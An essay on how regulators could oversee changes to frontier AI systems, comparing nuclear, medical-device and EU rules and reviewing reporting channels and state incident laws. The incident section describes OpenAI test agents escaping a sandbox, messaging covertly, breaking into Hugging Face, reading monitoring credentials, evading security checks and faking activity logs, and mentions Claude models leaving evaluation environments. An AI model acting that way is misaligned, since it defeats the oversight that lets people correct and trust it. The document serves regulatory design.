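The operator of an American reactor holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and keeps a safety analysis report, which does roughly the job of a safety case. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator may alter the plant without asking. The approach is decades old. The Federal Register (1999) notice that introduced today's criteria describes an earlier version under which operators could also make many changes without prior approval. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator works through three questions:

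1. Does the change affect what a part of the plant is designed to do, how that function is performed or controlled, or the analysis showing that it will work? If not, it is not a "change" in the regulation's sense.
2. Would it require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are part of the licence? If so, the operator needs the NRC's consent.
3. Would it meet any of eight criteria? If so, the operator again needs consent.

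Four of the eight criteria concern known dangers. Under these, the operator must ask for the NRC's consent if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. Two more cover an accident of a new type and a malfunction with a new result. Another covers the design limits of the barriers that keep radioactive material in.

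The eighth criterion is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful for AI. An operator needs consent to depart from the method of evaluation used in its safety analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Without this criterion, an operator whose change failed the approved calculation could look for a more lenient one. Developer A could likewise replace its 500 weekly attacks on the misuse filter with easier ones.

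If the alteration counts as a change but neither requires an amendment to the technical specifications nor meets any of the eight criteria, the operator may go ahead, but it must record why it thought consent unnecessary. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. Inspectors can then review the operator's reasoning using the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), inspection manual guidance on which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval.

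An operator could try to avoid needing consent by splitting one large change into several small ones. The regulation partly prevents this by treating the safety analysis as already including earlier changes, even if the operator has not yet submitted an updated report, so the second half of a modification can't be evaluated as if the first half did not exist. But this also means that each change is measured against a baseline that includes the increases in risk from earlier ones, and the regulation does not define "minimal" numerically. If an operator treated a 5% increase in the likelihood of a malfunction as minimal and made ten such changes, the likelihood would rise by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without the operator asking for consent.

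The nuclear criteria also depend on a thorough list of accidents that engineers have already analysed, which AI developers lack. Without such a list, "an accident of a different type" is not a clear test. The reporting interval would have to be much shorter than 24 months too, since a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in that period.

### Medical devices with a pre-agreed change plan

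The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device get future changes approved along with the device. The maker submits a *pre-agreed change plan*, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, and may then make the changes described in the plan without asking again. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what AI companies should put in a plan, but it is not binding.

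A plan has three parts. For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, they might work like this:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining the software twice a year on new scans from the same kinds of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance against pass marks set in advance, and deliver the update. The last of these includes telling users and, where appropriate, monitoring the device in use.
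- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Retraining might improve results for older patients and worsen them for younger ones, so the company would explain how its tests would reveal that.

The manufacturer decides whether a change fits the plan. A change fits only if the plan describes it and the company follows the protocol in making it. If the retrained stroke software misses its pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan, even though the plan mentions retraining. The ordinary rules then apply, and in most such cases they require a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change fits (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer must document its analysis. A device changed in breach of the plan is generally illegal to sell, so the FDA can seize it or go to court.

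A company could abuse this system by writing a plan so vague that it covers any change. The FDA therefore recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each tied to a test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company could also keep retraining and testing until a bad version passes by luck. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven will pass. A plan for Developer A should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

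American medical device law has a stronger defence against gradual drift than the nuclear regulation. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. When the earlier device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. However many small changes the plan allows, this baseline stays the same until the FDA clears the altered device in a later application.

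Few manufacturers have used change plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an arrangement for notifying users and an impact assessment. Some of the plans predate the final guidance. The researchers consider the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify its cause. Their figures don't show whether devices with plans are safer.

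The approach works best for parts of an AI system with one measurable job. For example, a plan could allow Developer A to retrain its misuse filter monthly as long as the filter still stops 99% of the defined attempts. The assistant itself is much harder to cover, because a plan can set pass marks only for effects that somebody anticipated. Further training meant to improve the assistant's Python could also make it better at finding security holes. Similarly, the FDA believes it would struggle to judge most changes to a device's intended use in advance.

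### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a *substantial modification*, so the system needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. EU product guidance says companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

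Changes the provider planned for do not count, including a system's continued learning within limits set at the start. This resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act does not specify in comparable detail what a planned change must look like. Providers therefore have, in CERRE's words, "a strategic choice" about how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but spares them reassessments later. A provider could also abuse the system by describing so many possible changes that nothing would ever be unforeseen.

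CERRE illustrates the boundary with a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to evaluate its own employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the shortlist cut-off, or receives an update in which the supplier has replaced the underlying model. Lowering the cut-off involves no new code or data, but it can change who gets rejected.

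Here too, providers make the initial judgement. Accredited assessors (notified bodies) will examine some modified systems, and national market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules. An authority can also overrule a provider that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk. To counter the splitting of changes, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. It would otherwise leave routine updates alone, to avoid discouraging improvements. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series and have an interest in that second recommendation. The recommendation is still sensible, provided the periodic checks are properly carried out.

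A change can also be harmless on its own but dangerous in combination with other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk gets a planned update that makes it more accurate. A second system uses those estimates to decide how closely to watch patients after an operation. Its makers validated it on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Formally, neither supplier has made a substantial modification.

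General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. The provider of an updated model must carry out the testing and reporting described earlier but does not need consent. Under guidelines from July 2025, another company that modifies the model may become its provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so much internal use may fall outside it.

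None of this has been tested much in practice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that this assumption poorly fits AI agents, which plan and act over long periods with little supervision.

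### Applying the tests to AI

It is tempting to classify changes by their technical type, so that new prompts go in the log and new models need consent. The retailer's cut-off shows why that would fail. The regulator of Developer A would do better to look at what a change does to the claims in the safety case, in which event the same kind of change can fall into any of the three classes:

| Change | Log | Notice | Consent |
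|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Shorter answers | New instructions on when to refuse, with all tests still passed | Instructions to run code before a programmer has read it |
| Further training | Experimental versions that never leave the test environment | Retraining within a pre-agreed change plan | A failed test, or an ability above an agreed threshold |
| New tool | A bug fix in an approved tool | A code formatter that works offline | A web browser |
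| Weakened safeguard | None | A looser filter setting that still stops 99% of attempts | A setting below 99%, or requests that bypass the filter |
| Wider internal use | More engineers doing approved work | A new team with the same tasks and controls | Letting the assistant help to train later models |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Developers can rewrite one in minutes, so they may not think of it as a change to the product. But a new instruction to run code immediately would invalidate the claim that programmers read the code before it runs, even if the model isn't retrained. CERRE groups revised prompts that unlock new capabilities with new tools, and lists altered filters and altered human oversight as other changes that can affect risk.

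The web browser is the easiest case because it takes the assistant outside its operating limits, which is equivalent to amending a reactor's technical specifications, and could cause an accident the safety case did not consider. Draft EU guidance on the cybersecurity of digital products, which CERRE describes, suggests a similar test for software updates in general, based on whether an update opens a new route of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

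Regulators should be more wary of weakening a safeguard than the size of the change suggests. Relaxing the filter so that it blocks 98% of attacks instead of 99%, perhaps because it refuses too many legitimate requests, would double the number that get through. Strengthening a safeguard should require only notice to the regulator, even when the change is large. If Developer A discovers on a Friday night that attackers have found a way round the filter, it should be able to close the gap without waiting for an official. Officials can check afterwards whether the repair broke anything else.

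The nuclear regulation is the best of the three examples for overseeing developers' internal use of AI models. It covers tests and experiments that the safety analysis does not describe, as well as permanent changes to the plant, so an operator cannot avoid the criteria by calling something a trial. An AI regulator could treat new internal uses of a model in the same way. The incidents in which Claude models got out of evaluation environments involved tests, so a rule about changes to products on sale would not have covered them.

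### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, which is the most consequential kind of internal use. The developer could then go ahead unless an agency extended the wait, so the rule falls somewhere between notice and consent. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor, because it would keep the cycle of AI improving AI from running out of control while people study the new model.

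Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait of its own, but reports differ on whether it is in force. Freedom Bunker writes that the company "now bars" such use for 14 days. A November 30 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, says that Anthropic "will adopt" the wait and may lengthen it over time. The Greek site Infocom describes a planned trial, with the 14 days starting when training ends. None of the reports names a model that has been through the wait, so it is safer to treat it as an announced trial than as an established practice.

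A fixed wait is attractive because it applies without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous, and because it gives outsiders time to review. Barrett and colleagues' review of one DeepMind safety case took about four person-months. Two people could do that in 60 days, but finishing in 14 days would take eight or nine people, even if the work divided neatly. The need for a delay may also be growing, since the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

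The main argument against waiting is that a developer could fall behind its competitors. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer, and it would apply again to each much stronger model. But it would be less severe than it sounds, because researchers could carry on with older models and the company would lose only the extra speed that the new one provides. A law covering all American developers would also largely preserve their positions relative to one another, though not relative to Chinese developers.

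Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving an official control over the waiting period. He thinks Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who would hold a kill switch over it, and that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let the incumbents write them. His concern applies most to the power to extend the wait. Requiring the regulator to publish its reason for each extension, and the question it still needs answered, could address this. Critics on the other side, such as Andrew Yoon, think the waits are too short to matter.

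Compliance is also hard to check. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and nobody outside can see whether it keeps to the 14 days. The boundary is blurred, because a model that designs better tests for deception is doing safety research, but the same tests might help engineers to train a more capable successor. A 90-day wait would be no easier to verify than a 14-day one unless somebody outside the company could see which jobs the new model is running.

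A developer could also get around the phrase "much more capable" by building three intermediate models, none of them much better than the one before, and reach the same result without ever triggering the waiting period. The remedy, as in American device law, is to compare each model with the last one that officials examined. Even then, the number of days that have passed is a poor measure of what evaluators have learned. If they finish in 20 days, the remaining 40 or more add little, and if they are still waiting for access on day 90, the deadline has achieved nothing. The law could make the fixed period a minimum and list the tests that must be complete before it ends.

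### A year of 200 changes

Suppose Developer A makes 200 changes in a year, and a supervisory team of 15 people has 3,000 working days. If a full review takes 10 days, reviewing every change would use 2,000 of those days, leaving 1,000 for inspections, incidents and everything else. If a second developer made as many changes, the reviews would need 4,000 days, more than the team has.

Under the alternative, 10 changes need consent and get a full review, 40 need notice and get a brief one, and the other 150 go in the log, from which officials pick 15 at random:

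| Class | Changes in the year | Number reviewed | Days per review | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Notice | 40 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Log | 150 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 65 | | 225 |

The total is 7.5% of the team's time. The same 15 people could handle changes from ten such developers in 2,250 person-days. Developer A could make most of its improvements without delay.

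The scheme saves time because the team doesn't check 135 of the changes. If Developer A has wrongly logged a single change that needed consent, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. With five such mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is only 41%. Sampling 60 logged changes would raise those figures to 40% and 93%, and the scheme would then take 360 days, or 12% of the team's time. That seems worthwhile for the first year, when nobody knows how well Developer A classifies changes. The team could reduce the sample later if it finds few errors.

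A larger sample would not help with changes that are harmful only in combination. Suppose 20 logged changes each lower the filter's success rate by 0.05 percentage points, so that together they take it from 99% to 98%. An official who reviewed any one of them would probably agree that it belonged in the log, because its effect is too small to notice. The weekly safety indicator might eventually detect the decline, but other properties of the assistant have no such measure. The team could check for drift directly by comparing the current assistant with the approved version every three months. At 10 days each, four comparisons would add 40 days to the original 225.

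In a two-day review, an official can read Developer A's test results but can do little to repeat the tests, and so may not notice a badly designed test. Sampling the log also cannot reveal a change that Developer A never entered in it. The team should therefore draw its sample from the company's own record of software releases and configuration changes, and check whether each sampled item appears in the log.

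## Collecting information between approvals

A change log records what Developer A altered in its assistant, but not how the assistant behaved afterwards or what problems engineers noticed and never passed on. A regulator can learn about these from periodic risk reports, incident notices, automated data feeds, routine meetings, unscheduled requests and protected reports from staff.

Bank supervisors handle a similar flow of information by combining light, continuous monitoring with occasional deep examinations. Large American banks send them figures daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading these. Michael Hsu, who headed the US agency for national banks until February 2025, describes three levels of supervision in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Software checks routine items such as required documents, officials continuously follow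 the bank's own risk reports and internal audits, and examinations deal with the serious risks. An examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. If the 15-person team that oversees Developer A assigned a dozen people to one, it would take 360 to 720 person-days, or 12% to 24% of the team's year. The team could carry out very few of these, so it would need the lighter monitoring to decide what to examine.

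### Periodic risk reports

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covers February to July and runs to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a gap in a safeguard that went unnoticed by the company for eleven months and led it to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. Much of the report goes beyond what Anthropic had to disclose, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and some of it is alarming.

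A report can also mislead without leaving anything out, because the developer chooses how to measure and describe its own situation. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the report in November and concluded that it understated the acceleration. METR had found a similar problem in the previous report, from February, writing in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It also doubted the evidence from a survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

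Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR compared the recent progress of the company's models with their progress in an earlier period, and estimated that they are improving nearly twice as fast. A regulator could avoid this confusion by fixing the measure in advance and requiring Developer A to use it in every report. The developer would need consent to change it, as under the nuclear rule on methods of evaluation.

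External reviews can correct a report, but slowly. METR reviewed the February report in May and the August report in November, when the earliest events in the latter were nine months old. The first review had some effect on the February report, since METR (2026) published a second version of the review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Illinois will require a broader check under SB 315, which makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

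California requires more frequent reports, but they can contain little. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A developer that carries out few assessments will therefore have little to report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided they give reasons where they can and keep the full text for five years.

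It is also unclear how many companies must send these summaries. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must send quarterly summaries. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

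### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A report every three or six months is too slow for a problem that develops within weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack anyone outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for most of the dates below, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert.

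| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents overloaded a shared internal service, which failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
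| July 10 to 13 | Agents found Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | Nothing; it did not yet know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, unaware that the agents were its own |
| July 19 to 20 | Another security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them with the break-in |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public the next day, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

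So OpenAI had the information it needed, but it was spread among people who did not put it together. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel reached a similar conclusion. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight does make the significance of the May traffic look more obvious than it was. The June alert is harder to excuse, because staff had traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network.

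### Incident notices and their deadlines

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
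- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the statute excludes only deception in evaluations designed to bring it out, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the incident did qualify. But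 that finding appeared on August 26, more than two weeks after the hearing, and the lawyer would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have chosen shorter deadlines than California:

| Regime | Normal deadline | Urgent cases | Who receives the report | Regular reports on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
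| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, also the police or a public safety agency | Every three months |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Periodic |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | 2 days under the code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | None for models never put on the market |

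The New York entries follow the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the information on periodic summaries comes from BillTrack50. Many of the Illinois duties will not begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

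New York's deadline is also stricter because the 72 hours begin when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by taking a long time to interpret the evidence. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York office can also write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature.

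The difference between the deadlines would have mattered in the OpenAI case if both states' laws had covered escapes from a test environment and the clock had started with the June 27 alert. New York would have received a report by June 30, ten days before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. California's deadline would have been July 12, during the break-in. But New York defines a critical safety incident in much the same way as California, so its shorter deadline probably would not have applied to the escape.

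The EU has a different gap, in its coverage of unreleased models. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks companies for a first report within 2 days of learning about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these companies since August 2026, some weeks after the break-in. But the duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI blames the intrusion mainly on an internal research model that it never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The Act might still apply to the smaller part played by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was offering it in Europe at the time.

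Regulators have reasons to define incidents narrowly. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The expert group whose work preceded the law warned that adverse events are hard to define and that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stronger California bill, now wants SB 53 toughened, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

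The available numbers suggest that officials could handle the reports a broader definition would produce. According to the state's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI has told California's Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and the complaint does not claim that each case was a cyberattack. SB 53's incident form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. At half a day per form, an official would spend 40 days on 80 of them. A sensible rule would therefore require Developer A to report every crossing of a test boundary within 72 hours, on a form no longer than California's, and to write a full account only of the cases officials ask about.

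Developers can still keep the number of notices low by classifying events as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording consequential decisions, including decisions to class incidents as minor, with the name of the person responsible and any objections. Developer A could send its regulator a monthly list of these decisions. Such a list would have included the June 27 decision to let OpenAI's evaluation continue and named the person who made it, and an official could have asked why.

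Some failures produce no notice because nobody recognises them as failures. If stroke-detection software overlooks a stroke and the doctor does too, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis and never suspect the software. A small number of adverse-event reports therefore doesn't show that a medical device is safe, or that an AI assistant is safe when its users cannot tell good code from bad. Regulators should also accept notices from outsiders, who may discover a failure first, as Hugging Face did. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a California reporting portal that accepts reports from the public. But SB 53 only permits the office to review these reports, while requiring it to review those from developers.

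### Automated data feeds

An automated feed sends selected measurements to the regulator without anyone having to write a report. American securities regulation relies heavily on such feeds. FINRA, which oversees brokers, receives records of trades across the market and uses software to search them for signs of manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the intermittent oversight in the EU's AI Act gives regulators poor tools for supervising and stopping AI agents. An automated feed would shorten the gaps between checks.

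Developer A's feed could carry the three safety indicators from its monitoring plan, plus the version of the model in use. The regulator needs to know immediately if the version changes or an outside connection succeeds. The filter's misses and the share of code approved too quickly are meaningful only as weekly figures.

A feed that covers many companies can produce more alarms than officials can investigate. The filter test in the earlier example gives a false alarm in 1.3% of weeks. With ten developers and 20 independent indicators each, the same rate would give officials two to three false alarms a week. Requiring a second test before an alarm goes to the regulator would reduce this to about two a year (0.0132 × 0.0132 × 200 × 52 ≈ 1.8). Developers would still log the first alarm, so officials could check later that nobody had repeated a test until it passed. News of a successful outside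 connection should go straight to the regulator, without waiting for a second test.

Data feeds miss anything that nobody thought to count, and a developer can make its figures look better by changing how it counts. AI regulators also face a problem that bank regulators do not, because an AI system may interfere with its own monitoring. In the OpenAI incident, according to The Next Web, the agents read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people. A regulator should therefore get its data from equipment that the system under test cannot alter, and occasionally compare the feed with the original records.

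### Routine meetings

Officials can use meetings to find out why a developer made a decision and whether anyone inside disagreed. A bank supervisor might ask a manager how they became comfortable with a particular risk, a question no standard form would include. The answer may show whether the manager, or anyone else, considered the risk carefully.

The main weakness is that the developer decides who attends the meetings. Compliance staff can rehearse their answers, and senior managers may not know about a problem. A supervisor who met only the people in charge of OpenAI's July response could not have learned what the May sightings meant, because those people did not know. Developer A's regulator could meet the heads of safety and infrastructure every month, each time choosing two engineers at random to speak with separately. It could also meet the board twice a year.

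Officials can also use meetings to connect information that teams have kept apart. At Developer A, they might ask the research and security teams separately about the most surprising thing an agent did that month, then compare the answers. If both teams described the same odd behaviour, somebody would have to explain it. Each meeting would take perhaps half an hour, though engineers who resented it could give uninformative answers.

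### Unscheduled requests

Officials can make unscheduled requests for information the developer did not expect to provide. These are particularly useful after an incident at another company. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three of the four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models mentioned earlier, and the fourth came to light later. Anthropic's search was voluntary, but a regulator could have asked every frontier developer to run the same search and report the result within two weeks, including how it searched and what it could not examine.

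Officials can learn a lot this way. The Attorney General's lawsuit made public the figure of 80 losses of control, while SB 53's reporting duty did not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major developer has identified. If the other developers have identified the same challenge, officials have a reason to ask them for their numbers too.

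A developer can respond to an unwelcome request with far too many documents, or interpret the question so narrowly that a truthful answer reveals nothing. It may also try to limit the subject. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on six days of on-site work at OpenAI, examined events between June 26 and July 13, a period that excluded the May sightings. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the incident. They could still learn a lot about the agents' behaviour, but could not judge what the company should have done with its early warnings. An official with legal powers should set the dates and the questions.

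Such requests take engineers away from other work, so about six a year would be reasonable for Developer A unless there is an incident. Officials should state in each request the question they are trying to answer. If Developer A can answer it with an existing document, the regulator should accept that rather than ask for a new one.

### Protected reports from staff

Employees may know about a problem that never appears in a report, a feed or a meeting. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they take it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to address it. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

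These protections might not have helped in the OpenAI case. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software service and notices strange traffic may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects anyone who reports a breach of SB 53. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Someone who had seen a few agents reach the internet in late May would have struggled to show reasonable cause for either belief. A regulator could make early reports easier by also accepting plain observations, such as an agent reaching a website it should not have been able to reach, and judging their significance itself.

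An employee in a dispute with a manager may exaggerate, and a company may discourage reports in ways that are hard to prove, such as leaving critics out of meetings. Officials should therefore check a report against another source before acting on it, without revealing who made it. The reporting channel has to be open all the time, but officials can infer little from a lack of reports, since the systems may be safe or staff may be afraid to speak. Employees and companies are also more likely to speak frankly if the regulator keeps their information confidential.

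### Sorting what arrives

Collecting more information creates the risk that officials will repeat OpenAI's mistake and leave two warnings in different places. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's basic approach is to trust companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while officials verify the companies' claims. One of the writers now works at California's emergency office and another at Anthropic, so they know the problem from practice but are not completely detached from it.

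An official sorting Developer A's notices could first check whether the event is still going on and could spread outside the company. If so, the official calls the developer the same day. Every other notice goes into one record under the safeguard that failed, whichever channel it came through. If a second event involves the same safeguard within 90 days, the official sends the developer a written question, even if both events look minor. Under this rule, the late May sighting at OpenAI might only have been recorded, but the June 27 alert would have matched it and prompted a question before July. The rule could also link unrelated failures, because a busy safeguard will occasionally fail for different reasons, but a question takes much less work than an examination.

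The effort adds up. The table shows what a year of information from Developer A might require from the supervisory team, with invented but plausible workloads:

| Channel | How often | Days of officials' time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Twice a year | 30 |
| Summary of internal use | Every three months | 12 |
| Incident notices | 40 short forms | 20 |
| Data feed | One day of checks a week | 52 |
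| Meetings | Monthly, including preparation | 48 |
| Unscheduled requests | Six a year | 30 |
| Staff reports | Four a year | 20 |
| Total | | 212 |

Together with the 225 days for reviewing changes, this comes to 437 days for each developer. Ten developers would need 4,370 days, well over the 3,000 available to a team of 15. With five developers, the team would have 815 days left, enough for a total of two 360-day examinations a year. Bank supervisors have had far more staff per company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

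### Dropping reports that nobody uses

Reporting duties tend to accumulate, because an official who abolishes one may get the blame if something later goes wrong. Hsu describes the same inertia in bank supervisors' annual planning, where most priorities carry over from the previous cycle. To counter this, Developer A's regulator could follow a short procedure:

1. Give every new report a named reader, a question it should answer and an end date 12 months away.
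2. Note each time the report leads an official to ask something, plan an examination or change a condition.
3. If a year passes without any such use, check whether another channel would reveal the same failure. If none would, keep the report.
4. If another channel would, suspend the report for six months. Developer A keeps the underlying records, so officials can still request them.
5. Abolish the report at the end of that period, unless something happened that it would have revealed sooner.

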